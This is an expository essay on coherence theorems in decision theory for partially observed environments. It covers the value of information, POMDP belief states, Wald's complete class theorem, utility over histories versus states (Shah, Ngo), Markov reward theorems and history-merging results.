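Looking therefore raises the chance of winning by 0.4. If the prize has utility 1 and an empty room 0, the agent should be willing to give up as much as 0.4 in utility to look. This is the gap between the two expressions in the explanation of why the proof fails. In 1966 Ronald Howard proposed measuring the value of information this way, by how much a decision maker would give up to resolve the uncertainty.

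The value of looking depends on the belief. If the prize is on the left with probability 0.95, looking adds only 0.05. Suppose looking reduces the payoff by 0.1, and let $p$ be the probability that the prize is on the left. Always opening left is then worth $p$, always opening right is worth $1-p$, and looking first is worth 0.9 whatever $p$ is. The agent should look if $p$ is between 0.1 and 0.9, and otherwise open the more likely door.

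On a graph, each of these three policies is a straight line, and the value of the best policy is the upper edge of the lines. Smallwood and Sondik proved in *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon* that the best achievable value always has this form when a finite number of steps remain. It is made of flat pieces and is convex, so between any two beliefs it never rises above the straight line joining their values. Kaelbling and colleagues connect this shape with the value of information. An agent whose belief is in the middle of the range is very uncertain and can't choose its actions well, so it tends to get less than an agent whose belief is near one end.

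An agent that cannot see the whole state may have to move away from its goal to gather information. *On the Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoff and Identifying Epistemic Actions in POMDPs* describes a three-by-three grid in which the agent starts at the top centre, between two possible goals. The reward is 1 for reaching the true goal and −10 for stepping on the wrong one. The agent can find out which is which only at the bottom centre square. The simulated agent moves down two squares to find out, then comes back up. If the two goals are equally likely, guessing at once would earn −4.5 on average, and avoiding both would earn 0. An onlooker who assumed that the agent could see everything would think it had wasted four moves.

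In a simple grid, the trip down is easy to identify as a search for information, but most actions both change the world and reveal something about it, and a POMDP does not distinguish between the two purposes. The same post mentions a 1994 study in which Tetris players moved pieces away from an obvious gap and then back again. These moves made sense only as a way of improving the players' information. An onlooker needs a model of how the player reasons to recognise such actions.

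### The complete class theorem

The closest classical coherence result for an agent that sees only a signal is in Abraham Wald's *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions* (1947), which considers decisions based on data when the true state of nature is unknown. Every decision procedure has a risk in each state, which reflects the losses from wrong decisions there. A Bayes solution is a procedure that minimises the average risk under some prior probability distribution over the states. Wald showed that, under weak conditions, for any other procedure there is a Bayes solution that does at least as well in every state.

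Suppose the agent can't look behind the two doors but gets a clue, "left" or "right", that is correct 80% of the time in either state.

| Policy | Chance of prize in L | Chance of prize in R |
|---|---|---|
| Always left | 1 | 0 |
| Always right | 0 | 1 |
| Follow the clue | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Do the opposite of the clue | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Blind coin flip | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In both states, following the clue gives a better chance of getting the prize than flipping a coin, so it dominates the coin flip. Anyone who wants the prize therefore has a reason not to flip a coin, even without any opinion about where the prize is. No policy dominates "always left", because every other policy does worse in L.

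If the prize is on the left with probability $p$, always opening left wins with probability $p$ and following the clue wins with probability 0.8. "Always left" is optimal if $p$ is at least 0.8. When $p$ is exactly 0.8, a clue pointing right reduces the probability that the prize is on the left to only a half. Following the clue is optimal when $p$ is between 0.2 and 0.8, and "always right" is optimal when $p$ is 0.2 or less. The coin flip is not optimal for any $p$ if the agent wants the prize.

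abramdemski (2018), in *Complete Class*, gives a geometric proof for problems with finitely many states, observations and actions:

1. Plot each policy as a point, with one coordinate for how well it does in each state.
2. Allow the agent to randomise between policies. The points it can reach then form a convex set, which contains the straight line between any two of its points.
3. Take a policy that no other policy dominates. The points that would improve on it form another convex set, and the agent can't reach any of them.
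4. Draw a line that separates the two sets (or a plane, if there are three states). The direction at right angles to this line gives a weight for each state. Scale the weights to add up to 1, and they are a prior for which the policy is optimal.

For "always left", one such line passes through (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.8). Its equation is $0.8x + 0.2y = 0.8$, so the prior probability of L is 0.8. Steeper lines through (1, 0) correspond to priors above 0.8.

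The proof depends on randomisation. In abramdemski's example, one option is worth 1 in the first state and 10 in the second, another is worth 10 and 1, and a third is worth 2 in both. Neither of the first two options dominates the third, but flipping a fair coin to choose between them does, because its expected value is 5.5 in either state. If the agent couldn't randomise, the third option would be undominated even though no prior makes it optimal.

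Chaganty (1986), in *On The Elementary Theorems of Decision Theory*, notes that when there are finitely many states and the agent may randomise, every undominated policy is optimal for some prior, with no further conditions. To show that every other policy has a better alternative among the optimal ones, most textbooks add two conditions on the set of achievable risks. The set must be bounded from below, so that risks can't fall without limit, and closed from below, so that it includes the points on its lower edge. Chaganty replaced boundedness with the weaker condition that the set has a lower edge. Small problems like the two doors satisfy all these conditions automatically.

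In the other direction, a policy that is optimal for some prior can still be dominated if the prior gives some states zero probability. Suppose the clue is always correct. For an agent certain that the prize is on the left, always opening left is optimal. But following the clue also wins in L, and it wins in R, where always opening left loses. A prior that gives every state a positive probability rules this out. The toy theorem avoids the same problem by requiring a policy to be optimal from every state.

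Some undominated policies are optimal only under priors that give at least one state zero probability. A commenter on *Complete Class* gave the example of forecasting the probability that a coin will land heads, with a penalty equal to the squared error. Forecasting 0 is undominated, since any other forecast does worse if the coin lands tails, but it is optimal only for someone certain of tails. abramdemski accepted the correction and changed the post.

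*Statistical Decision Functions* (Wald, 1950) also covers agents that gather information over several steps, including their decisions about how to continue experimenting at each stage and the cost of doing so. The geometric proof extends to any POMDP with a fixed number of steps and known transition and observation probabilities, because each complete policy has an expected utility from every possible starting state and the agent can randomise between policies at the start. Every undominated policy is therefore optimal for some belief about the starting state.

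This is a real coherence result, but it assumes that each policy has a numerical score in each state, so the agent must already have a utility function. Critics object that this assumes complete preferences instead of deriving them. If an agent can't compare some outcomes, its policies have no single score in each state, and the proof has no points to plot. abramdemski suggests starting with a ranking of the options within each state and applying the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem to get the scores. The post sketches ways to do without Independence and Continuity, but the rankings still have to be complete.

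The theorem also doesn't show that the agent has a prior. Another comment on the post points out that a method of choosing can always produce undominated results without maximising any weighted average. The weights that fit are then a description made after the fact. That description is enough to judge whether an agent is wasting opportunities, but it is weak evidence about how the agent works inside.

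### From choices back to utilities

The toy theorem derives utilities from behaviour in a world without probabilities, while Wald's theorem derives probabilities from behaviour when the utilities are known. Wentworth and Lorell want a theorem that derives both at once, and the two-door example suggests how much such a theorem would rule out.

If the agent has no clue and the prize is equally likely to be behind either door, every policy is optimal, whatever the agent wants. With the 80% clue, ignoring the clue and flipping a coin is not optimal for any agent that cares about the outcome. An agent that wants the prize should follow the clue, or always open the same door if it strongly believes the prize is there. An agent that wants the empty room should go against the clue, or always open the other door if it holds that strong belief. Each of the four deterministic policies can still be optimal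 for some agent. For example, "always left" also suits an agent that wants the empty room and thinks the prize is probably on the right.

The problem is easier if the onlooker knows the agent's initial belief and how the world works. The onlooker can then calculate the belief after any history. Let $P_\pi(s \mid h)$ be the probability that policy $\pi$ ends in state $s$, given history $h$. The policy is optimal after every history if and only if

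$$\sum_s \left[P_\pi(s \mid h) - P_{\pi'}(s \mid h)\right] u(s) \ge 0$$

for every history $h$ and every alternative policy $\pi'$. Each of these conditions is linear in the utilities, so in a finite problem a standard calculation can determine whether anything other than constant utility satisfies them all. This is a version of the toy theorem's test for hidden states. If the initial belief is also unknown, its probabilities multiply the unknown utilities and the conditions are no longer linear.

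Using beliefs as states therefore gives a coherence test, but only if someone supplies the beliefs. How much the test can show depends on whether situations recur, what the utility function may depend on, and whether the model of the world is correct.

**Recurrence.** The toy proof rules out an agent that chooses differently between the same two states. When beliefs serve as states, the proof applies only if the agent faces the same two beliefs again, which may never happen. In the corridor, the probability of being in the fourth square goes from 0.333 to 0.45, 0.736 and 0.851 as the agent keeps moving east without finding the goal. An agent whose belief keeps changing this way can't complete a cycle. The problem resembles that of branching worlds whose paths never merge, where the toy theorem rules out very little.

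Final-state utility helps here because it links choices made with different beliefs. Suppose an agent opens the left door when it believes the prize is there with probability 0.6, but opens the right door when it believes the prize is behind the left one with probability 0.7. The first choice requires $u(\text{prize}) \ge u(\text{empty})$ and the second requires the opposite, so the agent must be indifferent between the two outcomes, even though it never held the same belief twice. Two choices can be enough to show this when there are only two outcomes, but with hundreds the onlooker would need many more choices, and a wide range of utilities might still fit.

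**Linear rewards.** This link depends on the utility of a belief being the average utility of the states it covers. Kaelbling and colleagues argue that this rule doesn't reward an agent merely for believing that things are going well, though it may seem to. The agent calculates its belief from a correct model, so the probabilities in the belief are accurate and the average is the reward the agent can really expect.

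If the utility of a belief could be any function at all, an agent could value ignorance for its own sake. It might give up a tenth of the prize's utility to avoid the clue. A utility function that is highest at $p = 0.5$ and lower towards either end could make this optimal. Utility over final states can't, because the agent is always free to ignore what it learns. In the 60% case, the clue is "left" with probability 0.56, which raises the probability of L to about 0.857. Otherwise it is "right", and the probability of L falls to about 0.273. The probability of L still averages 0.6, but the agent's chance of winning rises from 0.6 to 0.8.

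As with rewards before the end in the visible case, a coherence test needs a limit on what the agent may care about. If the limit is too strict, it can exclude ordinary preferences. For example, someone may decline a medical test because they expect the result to spoil the next few months. A utility function can represent that preference if the outcomes include how the person feels. But the more an observer adds to the outcomes to allow for such preferences, the less behavior the coherence test rules out.

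**A known model.** The agent needs the transition and observation probabilities to update its beliefs. If it has these wrong, it can reason flawlessly and still do badly. Suppose it believes the clue is right 80% of the time, but the true rate is 30%. In the 60% case, it follows the clue and wins 30% of the time, although it could win 60% of the time by always opening left. Its choices satisfy the Bellman equation for its own model, but an onlooker who used the true probabilities would think it was making a mistake or didn't want the prize.

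Sinha and Mahajan see it as a major limitation that the method requires perfect knowledge of how the system behaves, because an agent that is still learning can't use it. If the agent treats the unknown rules as hidden state, it needs a prior over all the rules that might apply, and it can't recover the true rules if the prior leaves them out. Calculating the beliefs can also require a lot of computation, even when the model is correct.

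A Bellman equation doesn't always require a belief. Sinha and Mahajan consider an agent that keeps a summary of its history and updates it after each action and observation. If the summary predicts the next reward and its own next value as accurately as the full history would, the agent can treat it as the state and plan as well as if it remembered everything. The belief state meets both conditions, and in some problems a simpler summary does too, but a fixed window of recent observations generally doesn't. Anyone testing the agent's choices for coherence would still need to find out first which summary it uses.

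### Work since the toy theorem

No research paper since August 2024 seems to contain a version of the toy theorem for partly hidden states, although one may exist in a forum discussion or a less visible publication. Many later posts and comments link to *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, but none of the posts' titles suggests such a sequel. The most closely related papers address different questions.

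*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) assumes that agents succeed at a range of goals and examines what they must know about the world to do so. These goals refer to the real underlying states. A coherence theorem would instead have to start with an agent's choices and determine whether the agent has a goal at all.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) comes closer to that direction of inference. It builds on the economist Sydney Afriat's theorem that if any utility function explains a finite set of observed choices, then a concave one does too. In a concave utility function, each extra unit of a good adds no more utility than the last. The work also covers Bayesian revealed preferences, and its methods have helped to identify radars that adapt their behaviour. Afriat's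 theorem applies to separate choices, so an equivalent for POMDPs would also have to account for actions that are useful mainly because of what the agent learns from them before its next choice.

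## Utility over whole histories

Every coherence test so far has had to limit what utility may depend on. Rohin Shah objects that no coherence theorem supplies such a limit. If utility may depend on the whole history, an observer can describe any agent as maximising some utility function, whether or not the agent sees the state.

### A utility function for any behaviour

Take any deterministic policy $\pi$, however strange. After each history it picks one action. Now give every complete history a utility:

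$$U = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if every action in the history is the one } \pi \text{ takes at that point,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

An agent that follows $\pi$ gets utility 1 for certain, and any policy that might deviate from $\pi$ gets less on average, so $\pi$ maximises expected utility. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* restates the objection with the example of a creature that only twitches. If it twitches left, left, then right, its behaviour is optimal for a utility function that is highest for that sequence.

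This construction also works when part of the state is hidden. The test in the previous section worked only if someone supplied the agent's beliefs, but here utility depends only on what the agent sees and does, so the policy scores 1 whatever the agent believes about the hidden state. Suppose an agent that wants the prize looks behind the two doors, sees the prize on the left and opens the right door. That is a mistake if utility is defined only over "prize" and "empty", but if utility is defined over histories, the agent may simply value seeing a prize on one side and opening the other.

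For an agent that randomises, we can instead give utility 1 to every history that its policy could produce. The policy is then optimal, but any other policy that chooses among the same actions with different probabilities is also optimal. The utility function therefore no longer explains the agent's probabilities.

Shah disputes the step from coherence to goal-directed behaviour, roughly behaviour that seems aimed at accomplishing something. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* reduces his argument to two premises: any behaviour maximises some utility function, and not all behaviour is goal-directed. It follows that maximising a utility function doesn't make a system goal-directed. The commenter accepts the logic and adds that every object in the universe perfectly maximises some utility function of this kind. A system is dangerous because it has a goal and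 is good at achieving it, not because it maximises such a function. But the commenter thinks Shah missed an important connection between the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and goal-directed behaviour.

### World-states and world-trajectories

Richard Ngo's *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* addresses a disputed argument by AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that sufficiently optimised agents would appear coherent. Yudkowsky argued that incoherence leads to dominated behaviour, so strong enough optimisation should remove any incoherence that people could easily predict.

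Ngo objected that the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms concern hypothetical preferences at a single moment. The outcomes exclude each other, so nobody can watch an agent choose among them repeatedly. Yudkowsky's claim was about behaviour observed over time, which requires another definition of coherence, and Ngo tried two.

An outcome can be defined as a world-state, a snapshot of the universe at one instant. An agent is then coherent if we can give every state a fixed value such that the agent always takes the action with the highest expected total, counting the states it passes through and the best it can do from there. Past events matter only as evidence about present and future states. An outcome can also be defined as a world-trajectory, the whole course of the universe from beginning to end. A coherent agent's later choices may then depend on earlier events in any way.

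Ngo's example is an agent that pays \$50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, \$50 to go on to Berkeley, and \$50 to return to San Francisco. It has spent \$150 to end up where it started. The trajectory definition permits this, because the agent may prefer histories in which it travels in a circle. Shah's construction guarantees that some utility function fits this behavior.

Under the state definition the agent is incoherent, provided that it could have stayed put. To see why, let $v_F$, $v_J$ and $v_B$ be the dollar values of spending one step in each city. If the agent keeps going round, it gets on average

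$$\frac{v_F + v_J + v_B}{3} - 50$$

per step. Staying in whichever city it values most would bring at least the average of the three values, without the fare. So no values for the cities make the round trip the best plan.

Yudkowsky uses this kind of travel as an example of incoherence, so he presumably had states in mind. But Ngo knew of no theorem that requires an agent to care about states instead of trajectories, and no compelling argument that advanced agents would do so. He raised three problems with the state definition.

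Ngo was willing to assume that a very capable agent's goals stay much the same over time. No coherence theorem requires an agent to keep the same utility function, and people do change theirs, for example after blackmail or brain damage. But a very capable agent has a strong reason to preserve its utility function, because a change would affect what it goes on to achieve.

The second problem is that some reasonable goals concern trajectories. Suppose you want to write a book that at least one person reads every year for the next thousand years. In any given year there may be no record of whether anyone read it in an earlier year, or someone may have forged the records, so no single state shows whether you have succeeded. Shah gave the example of a musician who wants to play a great song from start to finish and wouldn't be satisfied to play the last note while falsely believing they had played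 the rest. Moral rules about how to act, rather than what to bring about, often concern trajectories too, and Ngo thinks almost everyone follows some of them.

No state ever recurs exactly. A traveller who returns to San Francisco is older and remembers the trip. If those differences count, the agent never faces the same choice twice, so its choices can't contradict each other. In practice we ignore such details. If someone refuses an ice cream and then accepts the same offer a second later, we call that inconsistent, even though the second offer was an ice cream plus the memory of refusing one. But the axioms allow an agent to care a great deal about that memory.

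### Memory as part of the state

The state in a POMDP doesn't usually include the agent's memories. In a footnote to the song example, Ngo argued that it has to in discussions of coherence, because otherwise an agent that goes from a state it knows to be good to one it knows to be bad, and then returns, would look incoherent even if it went there to learn something.

For example, a driver leaves a warm hotel, walks through the rain to a noticeboard to find out which road is open, and walks back. If the state records only her location, she prefers the noticeboard to the hotel and then the hotel to the noticeboard, so her preferences form a cycle and she gets wet for nothing. If the state also records what she remembers, she has moved from "at the hotel, road unknown" to "at the hotel, road known", so there is no cycle and she has learned what she went to find out.

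Ngo noted that one could use belief states instead, but he preferred to keep the POMDP because it treats the agent less as a mind outside the world. For example, we can ask what happens in a POMDP after the agent dies, but that question makes less sense if the states are the agent's own beliefs.

Putting memory in the state makes the recurrence problem worse, since an agent with a perfect memory can never return to an earlier state. Using a belief state partly fixes this, because different histories can lead to the same belief, but it may discard something the agent cares about. A musician at the last bar may have the same forecast whether or not the earlier bars went well, and still care very much whether they did. A utility function over her memories wouldn't capture this preference either, because she wants to have really played the song, and her memories could be false.

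Ngo concluded that we should stop using formal coherence to predict behaviour and instead talk about goal-directedness, which is openly subjective. He later doubted his two definitions but still stood by the post's general argument. His doubt doesn't affect the examples of the book and the song, which don't depend on the exact wording of either definition. His claim that no choices could reveal incoherence under the state definition is more vulnerable, because it depends on counting every small difference between states.

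### Choosing the outcomes first

Wentworth and Lorell reply that coherence concerns utility over outcomes specified beforehand, such as the final states in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*. Once we decide that only the city and the money count, the round trip wastes \$150, and the traveller can't justify it by pointing to the sunburn.

The reply concedes Shah's mathematics, which is why the toy theorem doesn't allow arbitrary rewards along the way. It also concedes that we can't predict anything by calling an agent a utility maximiser until we name the outcomes. It leaves open why a particular agent should care about those outcomes, which Ngo thought needed an argument.

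One proposed answer is to treat two histories as the same outcome if nothing that shapes agents, such as a training process or a designer, would select for one over the other. Nobody selects an agent for twitching in one random pattern rather than another, so all those patterns count as one outcome, and no utility function can single out the pattern that the creature followed. This blocks Shah's construction, but it relies on facts about how agents come into existence. A sceptic can fairly say that those facts, rather than the theorem, support the conclusion people drew from it.

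A participant in the discussion of *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* concedes more, saying that utility maximisation is mainly a convenient way to illustrate problems with powerful systems, and that most of these problems remain without it but are harder to see. If that's right, Shah's objection matters less than either side has supposed, but the case for those problems needs an argument other than coherence.

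### From histories to rewards

Another way to limit utility over histories is to add axioms about how preferences extend over time. Bowling and colleagues start with histories made of pairs, each an observation and the agent's next action. The agent has preferences between probability distributions over these histories. The hidden state doesn't appear, so the results cover both POMDPs and fully observed worlds.

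If the preferences satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, every history $h$ has a utility $u(h)$. We can turn this into a reward straight away by paying the agent, for each new pair $t$, whatever that pair adds:

$$r(t;h) = u(h \cdot t) - u(h),$$

where $h \cdot t$ is the history $h$ followed by $t$. These rewards add up to the utility of the whole history, apart from a constant. The trouble is that the reward for a step can depend on everything that came before it. For the book, a reader in the thousandth year earns the reward only if there was a reader in each of the other 999. A bounded agent may have no way to compute such a reward.

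Bowling and colleagues therefore look for a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest pair. Their extra axiom, temporal $\gamma$-indifference, concerns what happens when we put the same pair $t$ in front of two possible futures $A$ and $B$. It requires a number $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1 for which the agent is always indifferent between two mixtures:

$$\frac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t \cdot A) + \frac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}B \;\sim\; \frac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t \cdot B) + \frac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}A.$$

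A coin toss will decide which of two holidays someone gets, and one of the two will start with a day of waiting at the airport. If $\gamma(t) = 1$ for the wait $t$, the axiom requires that the person not care which holiday has the wait, even if one holiday is much better than the other. More generally, the axiom requires that putting $t$ first multiplies the gap in value between $A$ and $B$ by $\gamma(t)$, however $A$ and $B$ differ.

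The reward now follows in two lines. Set the utility of the empty history to 0. Because the utility of a mixture is the average of its parts, the axiom gives

$$u(t \cdot A) - \gamma(t)\,u(A) = u(t \cdot B) - \gamma(t)\,u(B).$$

The left side doesn't mention $B$ and the right side doesn't mention $A$, so both must equal a number that depends on $t$ alone. Call it $r(t)$. Then for every history $h$,

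$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h).$$

This is the Markov reward theorem. The converse also holds, so preferences have a representation of this kind if and only if they satisfy all five axioms. The factor $\gamma(t)$ is a discount that may vary from step to step. If it is always 1, the agent adds up its rewards. If it is a constant below 1, the agent discounts in the usual way. If it is 0 at some step, everything after that step is irrelevant. The preferences determine which of these applies.

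The two doors provide a small example. Suppose the agent's preferences give these numbers:

| The agent sees | and then | Reward $r$ | Discount $\gamma$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| closed doors | looks behind them | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| closed doors | opens a door | 0 | 0.9 |
| where the prize is | opens that door | 0 | 0.9 |
| the prize in its hands | stops | 1 | 0 |
| an empty room | stops | 0 | 0 |

A history in which the agent opens a door at once and wins has utility $0 + 0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$. If it looks first and then wins, the utility is $-0.1 + 0.9 \times (0 + 0.9 \times 1) = 0.71$. If a guess has a 60% chance of being right, guessing is worth $0.6 \times 0.9 = 0.54$, so the agent should look first. If the chance is 80%, guessing is worth 0.72, so the agent should open the door at once. Beliefs affect how likely each history is, but the agent can work out every reward from what it has just seen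 and done.

Temporal indifference narrows the range of utility functions but does not entirely block Shah's construction. Suppose a policy reacts only to the latest observation, and the agent receives a reward of 1 whenever it takes the action the policy prescribes and 0 otherwise, with no discounting. This reward is Markov, and the policy is optimal for it. An agent with fixed responses therefore still counts as a maximiser, even if those responses serve no purpose. Behaviour that depends on the more distant past is harder to represent this way.

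In *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) had already found a sequence of such restrictions for agents that see the state. In their running example, an agent can reach a state by either of two routes and then has two ways to continue. The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms alone allow the agent to prefer one continuation after the first route and the other after the second. The paper's memorylessness axiom rules this out by requiring the agent to rank possible futures from a state the same way whatever came before. The axiom leaves open whether the agent prefers the first route with the worse continuation or the second route with the better one.

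| Condition added to the four axioms | Form of the utility function |
|---|---|
| None | Any number for each trajectory |
| Memorylessness | A reward for each step, plus a positive multiplier on all that follows |
| Additivity | A plain sum of rewards |
| Only the start and end states matter | The change in a value attached to each state |

Additivity requires the difference in value between two futures to stay the same whatever comes before them. Bowling and colleagues show that additivity is the special case of temporal indifference with $\gamma(t) = 1$ throughout, and that memorylessness is temporal indifference without the upper limit on $\gamma(t)$. The toy theorem's final-state utility belongs in the last row, where an observer has the least room to invent a utility function after seeing what the agent does.

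### Preferences that don't fit

People can have sensible preferences that violate temporal indifference. Suppose someone wants the prize, but would be so ashamed of winning it by peeking that after a peek they would rather find an empty room. Peeking reverses their ranking of "prize" and "empty". A factor between 0 and 1 can shrink or remove the gap between two futures, but it can't reverse their order.

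An aversion to risk can cause a similar reversal. In a case that Bowling and colleagues describe, the agent first receives a random reward of 0 or 1, then chooses between an action that pays 0 and one that pays 1. It wants a high average total but subtracts a penalty for variance. If the first reward is equally likely to be either, always taking the 1 gives totals of 1 and 2, with a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. Choosing the opposite of the first reward gives a total of exactly 1 every time. If each unit of variance costs $\lambda$, the second plan is better when

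$$1 > 1.5 - 0.25\lambda,$$

which means that $\lambda$ is greater than 2. The agent then gives up a reward that it could have had, but only if it received one earlier. A policy that has forgotten the first reward can't do this.

Bowling and colleagues attribute the problem to temporal indifference and suggest adding the missing information to the state. If the state includes the running total, a reward for finishing on exactly 1 produces the policy. It doesn't reproduce the agent's preferences, however, because a variance penalty also violates Independence, which adding information to the state cannot fix. With $\lambda = 3$, the agent prefers a sure total of 2 to a sure total of 1. Yet it values an even chance of 1 or 2 at only 0.75, so it prefers a sure 1 to that gamble. Independence requires the opposite preference, because the gamble differs from a sure 1 only in replacing 1 with 2 half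 the time.

In 2021, David Abel and colleagues started from policies instead of histories and asked which sets of acceptable policies a Markov reward could pick out. In one of their counterexamples, an agent has the same two actions available in each of two states, and its policy is acceptable only if it takes different actions in them. Bowling and colleagues show that this violates temporal indifference, since the better action in one state depends on what the agent did in the other. Abel's group later found that a simple addition to the state solves the problem.

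Silviu Pitis began this line of work in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), where he asked whether a fixed discount can represent every rational preference. In his example, someone walks along a cliff forever on a high, middle or low path and can jump down but never climb back. Pitis assigns utilities to seven of the possible walks, including 100 for staying low, 0 for staying in the middle and 50 for staying high. These utilities seem rational, but no MDP with those three states and a fixed discount reproduces them. His axioms instead allow the discount to depend on the state and action, and even to exceed 1 for a while, as long as the agent discounts in the long run.

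The axiom can also fail when an agent has two goals that each satisfy it. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, describes an agent that values play and work. A day of play brings 0.5, and the agent discounts later play by half each day. A day of work brings 0.3, with a daily discount factor of 0.9. Adding the two together gives these values:

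| Plan | Total value |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play for one day, then work | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. But tomorrow the agent faces the same choice with the same numbers, so it plays again and ends up with the worst plan in the table. To follow the best plan, it has to remember that it has already played for a day. Pitis proves that if the goals may have different discounts, no weighted sum of them can always satisfy the axioms and also keep today's plans consistent with tomorrow's preferences. His solution is to enlarge the state, which adds one parameter per goal.

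Pitis also disagrees with starting from histories. He prefers to compare prospects, each consisting of a starting state and the policy the agent will follow from there. A finished history leaves out what might have happened. Two drivers may arrive home at the same time by the same road, one by driving carefully and the other by luck, and people often judge the two journeys differently. It is then unclear whether preferences over histories alone should satisfy even the basic axioms. Adding the risks to each history's description might restore the axioms, but this enlarges the set of outcomes again.

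*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) considers an outcome so bad that any chance of it outweighs every safe gain. This violates Continuity. If a safe option P is better than a safe option Q, adding even a tiny chance of disaster to P makes it worse than Q, so no mixture of P and disaster is exactly as good as Q. Utility must then be a pair of numbers. The agent first compares the chances of avoiding disaster, and considers other rewards only if those are tied. Under temporal indifference, the recursion $r + \gamma u$ still holds, but with a list of rewards instead of a single one.

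### What the agent sees and what its designer sees

Under partial observation, it matters whose histories the preferences are about. Bowling and colleagues call a goal subjective if the agent can compute the reward from its own observations and actions, and objective if it belongs to a designer who has a separate stream of observations and sends the agent a reward.

Suppose a cleaning robot's camera sees the floor but not the space under the rug. In one history the robot removes the dust, and in another a gust of wind blows the dust under the rug. The robot may have seen and done the same things in both. If so, any utility function over its own histories must assign them the same utility. The owner, who can lift the rug and see the dust in the second history, can prefer the first.

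The Markov reward theorem applies in both cases, but to different histories. For an objective goal, the owner's preferences over what the owner observes must satisfy the axioms, and the reward depends on the owner's latest observation. This reward can depend on something hidden from the robot, as the reward in a POMDP usually does. The robot can still try to maximise it, but it has to estimate what the owner will observe before it acts.

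The musician who wants to have really played the whole song has an objective goal, even though nobody else is involved. Her observations can mislead her about whether she played it all, so her goal is not a function of them. Goals about hidden states have the same structure. An observer who knows only what the agent saw and did can always fit a subjective goal by Shah's method, but may lack the information to tell whether an objective goal fits better.

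An objective goal can also make history easier to handle. A designer can keep a running total, treat it as one of the observations, and send a reward based on it, even if the robot keeps no such record. Bowling and colleagues propose handling the variance example this way. The system still needs memory, but the designer can keep it instead of the robot.

### Merging histories

Most of these repairs add something to the state, such as a running total, an earlier action, or a day of play already taken. Pitis's 2019 paper suggests a general method, which is to treat two histories as one if they end in the same state and the agent has the same preferences about what to do next. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (Haskell, 2026) develops this idea and shows how little an agent needs to remember.

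Haskell considers someone who observes a state in each period and chooses how much to consume, over a fixed number of periods. Their preferences may depend on all the earlier states and consumption, as with a person who has grown used to luxury. The axioms include completeness, transitivity and a form of continuity. The most important of the others is dynamic consistency: if one plan will be at least as good as another whatever happens next, it is at least as good now. With a further technical condition, the value of consuming $c$ now and following plan $f$ later takes the form

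$$U_t(h, (c,f)) = W_t\big(h,\; c,\; M_t(h, U_{t+1})\big).$$

Here $M_t$ reduces the uncertain future utilities to a single number, and $W_t$ combines that number with the value of consumption today. $M_t$ doesn't have to be an average, so the result covers some attitudes to risk that expected utility excludes.

Both functions still depend on the full history $h$. To shrink it, Haskell merges two histories if they meet three conditions:

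- they end in the same observed state;
- the person values every future plan equally after either one;
- if the same thing happens next in both, the longer histories also merge.

Suppose a person's habit in each period is the average of the previous habit and the latest consumption, and nothing else about the past affects their preferences. Starting from a habit of 0, consuming 4 and then 2 leaves a habit of 2, and so does consuming 0 and then 4. If the two histories also end in the same observed state, they merge, and the person needs to remember only the number 2.

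Haskell proves that the merged histories form the smallest state that can support this kind of recursive evaluation while keeping the observed state intact. A Bellman equation holds on the smaller state, and a policy that solves it does as well as any policy that uses the full history. This requires the options available in each period to depend only on the smaller state too. If they depend on something else in the past, the agent has to remember that as well.

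In Ngo's book example, the goal concerns a thousand years, but an agent pursuing it needs to add only one fact to the state, namely whether someone has read the book in every year so far. A goal about trajectories can therefore become a goal about states once the state includes the right memory. The reduction may not always be this large, and for some preferences no two histories can be merged into one state.

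Haskell's result assumes that the person always sees the physical state, so it doesn't cover a book whose readers leave no trace. In that case, the agent would need a belief about whether the chain of readers is unbroken. Haskell compares the smaller state to the belief state of a POMDP because both summarise the past, though the smaller state is used to judge plans and the belief state to forecast. An agent with hidden states and history-dependent preferences would need both kinds of summary, and the theorem does not show how to combine them.

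A small state also does not show that a goal is natural. Suppose a creature follows a fixed list of random twitches and has Shah's utility function. All histories in which it has departed from the list are worth 0 whatever happens next, so they merge. At any given time, all histories in which it has kept to the list merge too. The creature therefore needs to know only the time and whether it has departed from the list.

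## Bounded agents and limited memory

The coherence results for visible worlds assume that the agent sees everything relevant to what happens next. The results that replace states with beliefs assume instead that it calculates exact probabilities for whatever it can't see. People, animals and computer programs usually do neither, because the worlds they act in are far too large for their memory and computing power. One can therefore accept every theorem so far and still doubt that any of them describes a real agent.

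### Beliefs that are too large to hold

Suppose the state of a factory is given by 30 valves, each open or closed. There are $2^{30}$ states, so describing an unrestricted belief takes 1,073,741,823 numbers, one fewer than the number of states because the probabilities add up to 1. With ten more valves, it would take over a trillion.

If the valves were independent, 30 probabilities would be enough, one for each valve. But observations tend to link things that were independent. If a gauge shows that exactly one of two valves is open, the agent can't record this by giving each valve a probability of one half, because that would also allow both or neither to be open. Some worlds have enough structure to keep the belief small, but an agent can't rely on this.

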